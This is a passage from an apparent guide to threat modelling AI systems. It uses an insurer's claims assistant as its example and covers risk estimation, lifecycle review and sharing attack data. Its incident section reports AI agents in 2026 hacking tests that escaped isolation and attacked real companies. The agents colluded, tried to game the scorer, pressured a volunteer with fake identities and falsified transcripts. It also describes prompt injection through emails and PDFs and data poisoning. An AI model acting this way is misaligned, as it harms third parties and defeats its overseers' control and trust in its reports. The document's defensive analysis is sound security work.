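6. Combine the answers by simulation. The computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's stated ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times across all the experts.

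Murray and colleagues decided against attack trees because little data exists about particular networks and a tree would have needed too many estimates. The insurer doesn't have this problem because it has only one system to describe.

For the fifth step, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and level of difficulty, each expert gave the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again separately. A single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies by criminal groups, required up to 50 sets of estimates from each person and weeks or months of intermittent work.

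Repeating that for the other eight scenarios was too expensive, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds for all nine scenarios. One human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

The AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors explained the increase in all seven. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because, where the original ranges had a long tail of high values, the language model's ranges were often narrower and more even, which lowered the average. AI models have become much better at hacking since then, so the results for the "current" models of 2025 are out of date.

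The most important result is probably that the estimators disagreed. For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the language model's. They roughly agreed about probabilities, which differed by 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Nobody knows the true values, so this doesn't show which group was right. One expert seems to have overlooked the starting figure and gave an estimate that was a third of the level without AI.

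Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so that experts could find the particular factor they disagree about, which they couldn't do from a rating of "high".

The insurer can use the interview method with little effort. For each of the ten most important figures, three colleagues could each write down a low value, a high value, a best guess and their confidence, then compare their reasons for an hour and answer again. The team should keep the ranges as well as the final averages.

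### Rare, very large losses

People who give a best guess usually name the most likely value, which can be far below the average. Murray and colleagues converted some of their experts' answers to averages with a standard formula, which adds the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then divides by six. Suppose the insurer's lawyer thinks a successful poisoning attack would most likely cost $500,000, with a minimum of $100,000 and a maximum of $9.9 million. The average is $2 million, the figure in the team's table. Using her best guess instead would have put the expected loss from poisoning at $12,500, and the team might have dropped the threat from its list.

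The human experts' results for ransomware had a similar shape. The average damage lay above the middle half of the simulated outcomes, so more than three-quarters of the outcomes were below average. Readers need both figures, because the average is a poor guide to a typical outcome and the typical range leaves out the disasters that push the average up.

An average also hides the difference between regular losses and a rare loss that could ruin the company. The insurer would lose $50,000 to injected attachments three or four times a year, which it can budget for. On the figures in the table, poisoning has a 1 in 40 chance each year of causing a $2 million loss. The chance of at least one such loss in ten years is about 22%. If the company has only $1 million in reserve, that loss could close it, however low the yearly average.

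The team should therefore add a second test to the ranking, such as a rule that no threat may have more than a 1% chance a year of costing over $1 million. Poisoning has a 2.5% chance, so the insurer has to act on it wherever it ranks. Insurance could be reasonable even at a premium of $70,000 a year, which is more than the expected loss, because it removes the outcome the company couldn't survive. A grid would have hidden this risk because its top band, "over $100,000", would include both a $150,000 loss and a $2 million one.

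The 2.5% is very uncertain, since it comes from one person's memory and two guesses. For threats like this, the team can look for ways to limit the damage whatever the probability is. Requiring claims handlers to get a manager's approval for any payment above $5,000 would limit the cost of both a poisoned model and an honest mistake.

### Rankings fitted to a budget

A company sometimes decides what to buy and then ranks its threats to match. Cox observed that different people can give the same risk opposite ratings, and Talbot warns that people with an agenda can produce misleading ratings. Dollar estimates are no less open to this than colour-coded risk matrices.

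Suppose the insurer's IT director has already promised to buy the $100,000 filter. In an early draft of the ranking, the success rate of injection campaigns was 20%, at which the filter would lose money. In the next draft, it is 37%. The change is suspicious unless the red-team test took place between the two drafts. Dated copies of each draft, with a reason beside every changed figure, would let an outsider check.

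Other signs are visible in the finished document. The line between "fix now" and "accept" may fall exactly where the budget ends, or every threat above it may match a product from the same supplier. The estimates may have no ranges. The line can also move while the scores stay the same. The 2026 STRIDE-AI paper defines critical scores as 20 and above in its text, but as above 20 in a caption. The case study's threat scored exactly 20, so a company that paid only for critical fixes could have justified either fixing it or leaving it.

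The simplest protection is to have people estimate the threats before they see any prices, and to include somebody who gains nothing from the result. Gekker and colleagues disclosed their commercial interests to their reviewers, who had to judge whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the companies involved. A team can also work out what figures would make its preferred purchase a bad choice. For the filter, that figure is a success rate below 25%, and the team can run more tests to find out whether the rate is that low.

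If the insurer can't afford to deal with poisoning this year, it can legitimately wait, but the threat model should give the estimated loss, the reason for waiting and the name of the manager who accepted the risk. Lowering the estimate to make the threat look small would leave next year's team with a false figure.

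## Revising the threat model from training to retirement

The insurer's ranking is accurate, at best, on the day the team finishes it. If the developer replaces the model or somebody connects a second mailbox, the measured success rates and some of the arrows on the map no longer describe the system. The team doesn't have to start again each time, but it needs a list of events that require it to review particular entries, and a named person to deal with each one.

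### Events that should reopen a threat model

| Event | Example at the insurer | What to redo | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data source | Customers can send photographs through an app | Data flows, poisoning threats, error estimates | Manager of the claims archive |
| New base model | The developer replaces the hosted version | Every measured success rate, every accepted risk | Manager responsible for the assistant |
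| New tool or permission | The assistant can issue payments | Attack trees, adversary profiles, cost of a success | Whoever approves the permission |
| Incident or near miss | A handler spots a stranger's address in a draft | Number of attempts, chance of detection | Head of security |
| Newly published attack | ATLAS adds a technique | The four questions for catalogue entries | Head of security |
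| Removal of a part | The company changes its log supplier | Leftover copies and passwords | IT manager |

An entry's owner should be able to delay the change or switch the system off, and shouldn't be an adversary listed in the entry. The engineer who maintains the export script knows the monthly upload best, but the team has listed her as someone who might poison it, so someone else has to own that entry.

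Near misses deserve as much attention as incidents. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says he expects near-miss reports to be the most valuable, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. Gekker and colleagues suggest a formal review whenever an AI agent gains an ability such as changing live systems, calling outside services or creating further agents.

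Some changes are too small to trigger a review. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 breach notes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so the team also needs to reread the whole threat model on a fixed schedule. Anthropic reissues its report on the risks of its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A quarterly review would suit the insurer.

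### What the developer has to tell the deployer

The insurer can't inspect the hosted model, so its threat model depends on what the developer discloses. At handover, and again with each new version, the developer should supply:

- the exact model version, and how much notice it will give before changing it
- the attacks it tested, the number of tries, and the safeguards that were running
- the weaknesses it knows about and hasn't fixed
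- the safeguards that operate on the deployer's route of access, and those the deployer must add
- the tools and permissions it had in mind when it tested the model
- what customer data and fine-tuned weights it keeps, and how the deployer can have them deleted
- how soon it will report a break-in, and to whom.

Developers can easily leave the fourth item vague. After the July breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model will break into the computers around it, and found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's own software and instructions. A deployer that rents the model and writes its own instructions can't count on that reduction. Safeguards can also be missing from one route without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic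 introduced the filters, to April 2026.

The deployer has to pass information back to the developer. If the insurer plans to let the assistant issue payments, the developer may know of an attack that matters only when the assistant can do so. Outside testers also need a proper handover, because they run the model in an environment the developer doesn't control.

### Three tests that reached real systems

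In July 2026 three organisations discovered that AI agents they were testing had acted against real people or companies. All three were measuring how well models could hack and had switched off safeguards that limit the public versions.

OpenAI had assumed that its agents had no access to the internet or to each other. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

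Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They were looking for a way round a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't contain, so the attack gained them nothing.

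These numbers are approximate. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates their review covered and could redact their report. They relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the work.

OpenAI had evidence before July that isolation was failing. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alarm led staff to a test run, and they advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but the people who led that response didn't know what the messages meant.

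Any of these events should have prompted a review of the threat model's entry on isolation. The revised entry would put a trust boundary around every service that several agents share, and include the assumption that agents may cooperate. It would also need one owner who receives all reports of such events and can keep the tests stopped. OpenAI now plans to use several independent controls for each security goal, with regular automated attempts to break them.

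Anthropic's failure also concerned isolation, but its models had no barrier to defeat because the internet connection was open. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's instructions to the models stated that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company whose test environment it was using.

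The scope of the test was also unclear, since the instructions didn't limit where a model could look for the answer. One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs the model attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

The revision is to have someone check every connection before a test starts, and to list in the instructions which systems the model may attack. Monitoring also needs its own entry. The earliest incident took place in April, and the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair, because the search began only after OpenAI's announcement. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing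 after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company has since planned new rules for outside testers and assigned 150 product engineers mainly to security.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

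Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). That rate would be a poor forecast for other tests, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had also thought that models with safety training didn't need to be told to leave real people alone. Nobody had built monitoring for the test itself, so the behaviour continued for three days before general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. AISI will now require a reason for internet access in each test, watch runs as they happen and check that the tasks can be solved as intended. It published an update on this work on 1 October.

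Any team can apply the lesson of AISI's experience by attaching an expiry condition to each risk it accepts. For example, the insurer might accept an occasional wrong sum in a draft "while a handler sends every report and the model version is unchanged". The next model update would then automatically reopen the decision.

### The AI system as a source of attack

Anthropic now writes that a capable agent is a substantial threat in itself, even with no sensitive information nearby. Before these incidents, a test range of fictional companies seemed low-risk because it held nothing worth stealing. Testing is especially risky because it combines the newest models with reduced safeguards and very hard tasks. A stage table usually records who has access to the system during testing, and it should now also record what the system itself can reach.

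The team can describe such an agent in an ordinary adversary profile. Its aim is to finish the task or get a high score. Its knowledge covers its training text and whatever it can look up. Its access includes everything it can reach with its tools and passwords, and any service it shares with other agents. Its skill may match a professional's, and its resources are the computing time of all the copies running at once.

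OpenAI concludes that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or are limited by human attention. Agents can also combine separate weaknesses, so the team should check whether a step in one attack tree makes a step in another easier.

Gekker and colleagues, whose experts ranked threat models of this kind fifth for cost-effectiveness, define the problem more narrowly. They focus mainly on an attacker, either a person or another AI system, who directs an agent against the computers that host it. They add that most of the work would also help against a model that did this without being directed.

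In their account, an agent combines an employee's broad access with an outsider's ability to act on a large scale. They propose cataloguing what agents can do better than people, such as running thousands of attempts in parallel, and what agents can't do, such as plugging in a USB stick or reading a password in a notebook. They also warn against relying on one agent to approve another's actions, because agents trained on similar data tend to have the same blind spots.

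Three of the authors with a commercial interest in the paper's recommendations work for Irregular, whose test environment was involved in Anthropic's incidents.

### Doubts about treating a model as an adversary

"Adversary" suggests hostility, which the evidence doesn't clearly support. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and in July it said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the intruding agent "wasn't trying to break things". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, uses the term "genie behavior", which recalls the folk-tale spirit that grants wishes too literally. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

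Misunderstanding explains only part of this behaviour. In all four runs against the real company, Opus 4.7, the oldest Anthropic model in the incidents, recognised that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. The newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the Hugging Face attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

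Anthropic described the problem in stronger terms in a later assessment, writing that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

A threat model doesn't have to settle what the agent intended. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat covered harmful events without malice, and a firewall rule works the same way whatever the motive. The adversary profile helps decide what an agent must be unable to reach. It also gives a reason to keep evidence out of the agent's control. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, all on a small scale, and a monitor that relies only on such transcripts could be misled.

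But a team that thinks only about adversaries may strengthen containment and overlook simpler remedies. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated clearly which systems were in scope. Impossible tasks contributed to the behaviour at both OpenAI and AISI, and testers can repair or remove such tasks. The team should therefore list the agent twice in the threat model, as an adversary for designing containment and as a failure mode for finding causes.

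It is uncertain how far the problem extends to ordinary products. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, and OpenAI says the review system in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. Both statements concern systems with safeguards, so they are less reassuring for a company that gives an agent wide permissions and no monitor. A short entry in the threat model is enough for the insurer's assistant until somebody gives it another tool.

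### What rules and standards require

Most of the documents that call for threat modelling are voluntary. Under the UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, developers and operators of AI systems should model threats, including AI-specific ones such as data poisoning. They should review the results regularly and whenever someone adds or changes a setting. A developer that finds a threat it can't resolve should tell the operators so that they can add it to their own threat models.

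The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, in the winter of 2025–26. The standard covers the lifecycle from design to disposal. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but the insurer could require it in its contract with the developer. The requirement for regular review matters because AISI continued to allow internet access while the models became more capable. A team that reviewed its threat model only when settings changed would have missed the problem.

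Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. In practice, this applies to the small group of developers with the most capable models. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. These developers can use the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act.

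Developers that sign up to the chapter work out scenarios for how serious harm could arise and state which kinds of attacker their security should stop. The chapter's measures against insiders also cover theft or sabotage by the models themselves. Developers must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if a change such as a new tool undermines the reasoning in them. None of this applies to the insurer, because it only rents a model.

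NIST's profiles adapt its general security guidance to AI and are voluntary for private companies in the United States. A 2024 profile on secure software development recommends including threats to models, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights, in risk modelling. NIST published a preliminary draft of a wider Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive, joint guidance from US, UK, Australian and New Zealand agencies encourages risk assessment throughout a system's life.

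### How to tell whether a threat model is live

A company can meet most of these expectations on paper with a document that nobody uses. One way to find out is to trace each threat to a control and a test. The insurer's table might begin like this, with illustrative dates and results:

| Threat | Control | Test and latest result | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant fetch a stranger's record | The lookup tool opens only the sender's record | 400 planted emails, 3 June: no leaks | The model or tool changes |
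| An employee poisons the monthly upload | A second person approves changes to the export script | Attempt to change the script alone, 14 May: blocked | Either person leaves |
| A thief takes real records from the test environment | Invented customers only | Search for real policy numbers, 1 July: none found | Anyone copies live data |

An outsider can read such a table from threats to tests or from tests back to threats. If a threat has no test, its control is untested. If a control addresses no threat, the company may be able to stop paying for it. A test with no threat may be left over from a supplier's demonstration. Anthropic's new tests include a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which anyone can trace to the incidents in July.

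Linking a threat to a test always requires an assumption. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes how developers usually identify ways a model could cause harm, then design substitute tasks to measure them. It argues that developers should state their assumptions explicitly. The insurer's assumptions would include the belief that emails written by its engineers resemble those a dishonest claimant would send. With that stated, the team will know which test result to distrust if a real attack looks different.

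An auditor could also check dates by taking the last ten changes from the IT department's records and looking for a matching entry for each in the threat model. If the model version changed on 3 March and the next entry is from June, the success rates were out of date for three months. Four quarterly entries of "reviewed, no change" are a bad sign if the assistant gained a new tool in the same year. If the threat model is kept up to date, its risk ratings should sometimes rise, as when Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August.

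### Revisions at retirement

After the company switches the assistant off, the threat model has to stay open until someone has accounted for every copy of the model and its data. Copies are easy to miss. During OpenAI's response to the July breach, staff had reported by 23 July that every workload using the family of models behind the attack was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

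The insurer should work from its map, since people are unlikely to remember every copy. It needs written confirmation that the developer has deleted the fine-tuned weights and the uploaded correspondence, and that the log supplier has deleted its copies of customer records. IT staff must cancel the passwords for the mailbox and the database, including any in the test environment. If the insurer is legally required to keep some claims records, their entry on the map stays open, with an owner and a date for deletion.

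## Sharing attack data between companies and with governments

Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins in July 2026 by searching old test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Sharing attack data can help other organisations in the same way. The term covers attack records, incident reports, malicious inputs and indicators that others could use to defend themselves.

Companies used to keep nearly all data about attacks on their AI systems to themselves. In July 2022, research centres at Georgetown and Stanford held a workshop on weaknesses in AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report on that workshop, said that organisations rarely told others about the attacks they saw. Several participants from industry and government wanted regular exchanges, but no trusted forum existed. There are now several forums, but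 the experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues still ranked information sharing second in importance among all areas of AI security, and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

### What a recipient needs

Suppose the insurer's log shows that the assistant looked up a stranger's record. The assistant was following an instruction on the last page of a PDF. The head of security wants to warn the model's developer and other insurers.

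A developer has to reproduce an attack before acting on it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 forms for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers said they need to know the model, its exact version, the route of access (a website, an API or another company's product) and the location, because laws differ. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Recipients also want to know whether the sender has published the attack or is about to, since that affects how quickly they must act. Only two of the 12 forms ask about this: Google's and the one from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of security flaws.

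Another insurer can't change the model, so it needs different details: the planted text to test its own assistant, the log pattern to search for past attacks, and a description of any defence that worked. Both recipients also need to know how many tries the attack took, because an attack that works once in three tries is more urgent than one that works once in 3,000.

Gekker and colleagues recommend putting speed before completeness, partly because a weakness found today may no longer matter in a few months, once developers have changed their models. The insurer could send a short warning on the first day and the full record after its investigation.

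### Cleaning and labelling a record

Before sending anything, the insurer has to remove customers' names, policy numbers and any passwords. Blacking them out may prevent the recipient from replaying the attack, for example if the planted instruction asked for a particular policy number. It is better to rebuild the attack in the test environment with invented customers, check that it still works, and send that version. The insurer should keep the original securely in case the developer has questions.

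The record also needs a label showing how widely recipients may share it. Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol. Red means only the named recipients may see the material. Amber allows sharing within their organisation and with clients who need it, green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear allows sharing with anyone. The insurer might label its description of the attack green and the working text amber.

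These labels limit who may see a record but not what they may do with it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has an agreement that also limits use. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, members may use shared material to improve detection or to generate training examples that close a known safety gap.

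Training on shared attacks makes them less useful as tests, so a recipient should keep some of them out of training.

### Common formats

Large companies receive more warnings than their staff can read, so they need records that software can process. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is the usual format. A STIX file can describe an attacker, a technique and an indicator, show how they are connected, and carry a traffic-light label. The indicator is typically a hostile web address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, which the recipient's software can block automatically. Organisations' computers fetch STIX files from one another using a protocol called TAXII.

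Attacks on language models don't fit this arrangement well. A claimant can reword his planted instruction and get the same effect, so a filter that looks for the original wording will miss the new version. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that agent failures often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy".

A STIX file can point to an entry in ATLAS and include the text of a malicious prompt. But STIX has no agreed fields for details such as the tools a model could use or the share of attempts that succeeded, so two companies would probably record them differently. Gekker and colleagues propose extending STIX, TAXII and ATT&CK to cover attacks on weights, training pipelines and the computers that run models. They prefer this to creating a separate set of standards for AI, which seems right because security teams already have software that reads STIX.

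Longpre and colleagues found no machine-readable standard in general use among the organizations that pass on reports of AI flaws. Their reporting system produces files in JSON-LD, a general format for linked data. For now, the insurer could send an ordinary STIX file with an ATLAS identifier and attach the AI-specific details as a table.

### Voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting

Information sharing and incident reporting have different purposes, although people often use the terms interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum describes sharing as a continuing exchange in which everyone gives and receives information, usually by choice and before anything has gone badly wrong. Incident reporting is a formal, usually one-way notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition. A law or order usually requires it, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems.

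The same event can call for both mandatory reporting and voluntary sharing. If a failure in a hospital's AI system harmed a patient, the system's supplier might have to notify a regulator, and it could also warn other suppliers about the cause. A near miss would probably fall below the legal threshold for reporting, so other suppliers would hear of it only through voluntary sharing.

The Forum warns that broad reporting duties can discourage voluntary sharing, and says that joining a sharing group shouldn't in itself create a duty to report. Reporting laws would bind its member companies, so they have an interest in keeping those laws narrow, but the concern is still plausible. If any message to the group might become a regulatory filing, engineers will ask a lawyer to read it first, and an attack warning could reach other members a week late.

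Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies keep voluntary promises. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would share information about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that nobody set up a way to monitor this or the seven other commitments. They scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024, and the average across all eight commitments was 53%. A low score may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise, and the public can't tell which. Regulators therefore have good reason to require reports of serious harm, because companies with the most to hide are the least likely to report it voluntarily.

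### The sharing bodies

Five channels matter most in the United States, and two of them are still plans.

| Channel | Senders | Recipients | What they send | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large companies | Each other | Flaws and jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | Running since March 2025 |
| MITRE's AI incident sharing | Anyone | MITRE, which coordinates with other bodies | Incidents in any AI system | Open |
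| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Organisations with AI incidents | Affected organisations and reviewers | Incidents and near misses | Proposed in August 2026 |
| AI information sharing and analysis centre | Companies and government agencies | Each other | Threat intelligence and incident reports | Planned |
| Gold Eagle | Companies and agencies that find flaws with AI | Software makers, system operators, agencies | Flaws in software | Running |

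The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has used some of this material to write guidance and build test sets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and computer security. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives the number of records or describes a single fix, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement achieves. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers and is exploring what it could share with governments, but a deployer like the insurer cannot take part.

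MITRE accepts reports about any AI system from anyone. Its form is the longest of the 12 that Longpre and colleagues compared, with 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory. It covers 19 of the kinds of information they looked for, while OpenAI's form for security researchers covers 11. But a small company might take an afternoon to complete MITRE's form.

SAFE is a proposal from NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 member organisations. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the draft provides for confidential reports, prompt notice to affected organisations, and joint reviews of the model, its tools, the monitoring, the staff and the suppliers. SAFE might then publish tests and detection rules for anyone to use. No single vendor would control its findings. The backers have invited the public to help write the guidelines, so the details could change. The proposal would suit the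 insurer well if deployers can take part on equal terms, because many AI incidents involve a combination of parts that no single developer supplied.

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets companies in one industry exchange security information. Banks and energy companies have had them for years. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for an AI ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, object that the planned centre would serve industries that use AI in critical infrastructure but leave out the companies that develop the most capable models. They propose including those developers, the operators of their data centres and the national security agencies. Companies would share incident reports and details of new attacks, while agencies would provide profiles of attackers and warnings about current operations.

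Gekker and colleagues also favour a dedicated centre because one institution could combine reporting, analysis and contact with government. They see the Forum as a start, but think it has too few participants and too little depth on security.

Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI has found in software, not attacks on AI. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Department of War run it under Executive Order 14409, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. AI tools now find flaws faster than software makers can fix them. Gold Eagle checks the reports, removes duplicates, decides which flaws are most urgent, and passes them on through an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon.

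If an AI tool found a flaw in the insurer's PDF converter, Gold Eagle might speed up the repair. It wouldn't help with an instruction planted in a PDF, which exploits how the model processes text. Gold Eagle also doesn't take reports of active break-ins, which still go through the normal incident channels.

### Trade secrets

A detailed attack record can reveal details of the sender's product, such as its hidden instructions, the name of an unreleased model or how a filter decides what to block. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could well have the same weakness.

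The Forum's remedy is to keep the agreement narrow and restrict what recipients may do with the material. Gekker and colleagues suggest removing identifying details, combining several incidents into one account, and giving different recipients different levels of detail. Each of these makes a record safer to send but harder to use. For instance, if the insurer leaves out the assistant's instructions, another insurer may be unable to tell why the attack worked. The first insurer could instead send a short set of dummy instructions that is vulnerable to the same attack.

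### Competition law and liability

Rivals who regularly exchange information about their products may face accusations of collusion. For example, if three developers learn of the same jailbreak and all delay a release until they have dealt with it, their customers might suspect that they agreed to hold back products.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("CISA 2015", which is separate from the agency CISA) removes much of this risk for conventional cyber attacks. The Act exempts companies from antitrust liability for exchanging cybersecurity information with each other. It also preserves the trade-secret status of material they share, exempts that material from freedom-of-information requests, and limits how federal agencies may use it (Perkins Coie, *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015*, 2025).

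The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", but it is unclear whether this covers data poisoning. Congress plainly had in mind things like a stolen password for a developer's training servers. If an attacker instead puts 250 poisoned pages on his own website and the developer's software collects them, it is uncertain whether a court would treat those pages as a threat indicator, because the attacker has not broken into anything. Banerjee and Aarne write that sharing information about such attacks is "not necessarily protected under existing antitrust safe harbors". This is a brief remark in a policy paper, not a legal opinion, but it is enough to make a cautious company hesitate.

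One proposal is for the Department of Homeland Security to create an explicit exemption for attacks on machine learning. The department might need Congress to act, since the existing exemption is in a statute. A bill to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would add a definition of AI, but that wouldn't by itself make poisoned training text a threat indicator. Congress could settle the question by listing training data and model inputs among the things an indicator can describe.

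A sender also has to worry about lawsuits. If the insurer writes that its assistant disclosed a customer's address, the customer's lawyer could seek that record as evidence. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties or legal liability. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) argues that the Act let companies share without fear of crippling litigation. The law firm credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked American telephone networks.

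Where the Act's protection is doubtful, Mondaq's article suggests that companies look for protection in the contract or terms they share data under. A contract can oblige other members to keep the insurer's record confidential, but it can't stop a customer from suing, so it gives weaker protection than a statute.

### The 2015 Act's expiry date

In November 2026 the Act was in force but due to lapse on 11 December. It had already lapsed twice. It first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress restored it that November until 30 January 2026. After another short lapse, a law signed on 3 February renewed it until the end of September 2026 and applied the renewal retroactively. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes the latest extension, which Congress attached to a temporary spending bill.

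Retroactive renewal protects companies that shared data during a gap, but they couldn't have known then that renewal would come. A lawyer advising a company in October 2025 on whether to send a record had to assume that the protection might never return.

The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. On 1 November, 35 business associations urged Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) lists banks and utilities among the industries behind the campaign. The Senate is holding up the extension because Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's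 *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Senate also failed in July to open debate on its own version of the defence bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), dated 17 November, calls the future of that bill uncertain because control of both chambers is about to change.

Industry associations say that Gold Eagle would be at risk without the Act's protections. They are lobbying for renewal, so they may be putting the case as strongly as they can. A count of the records companies shared before, during and after the Act's two earlier lapses would be better evidence of how much companies rely on it.

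A company that shares attack data should note the date and legal basis of each record it sends, and decide before 11 December what it will do if the Act lapses. It could keep sharing under contract, or share only records that contain no personal data and describe no harm to a customer.

### Personal data in prompts and logs

A record of an attack on a language model usually includes the prompt, and people put private information in prompts. The insurer's log is more sensitive because it also holds copies of customer records. The 2015 Act protects companies from liability for disclosing personal information related to a cyber threat, but it is an American law. If the insurer has customers in France, it also has to comply with European data protection law.

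Removing names may not be enough to anonymise a record. "The oak came through our roof on Mill Lane on Christmas Eve" identifies a household to anyone who lives nearby. For a single record, the insurer can avoid this problem by rebuilding the attack with invented customers. If it wants to share a month of logs, it should leave out the text and send only counts, such as the number of lookups in which the sender and the customer didn't match.

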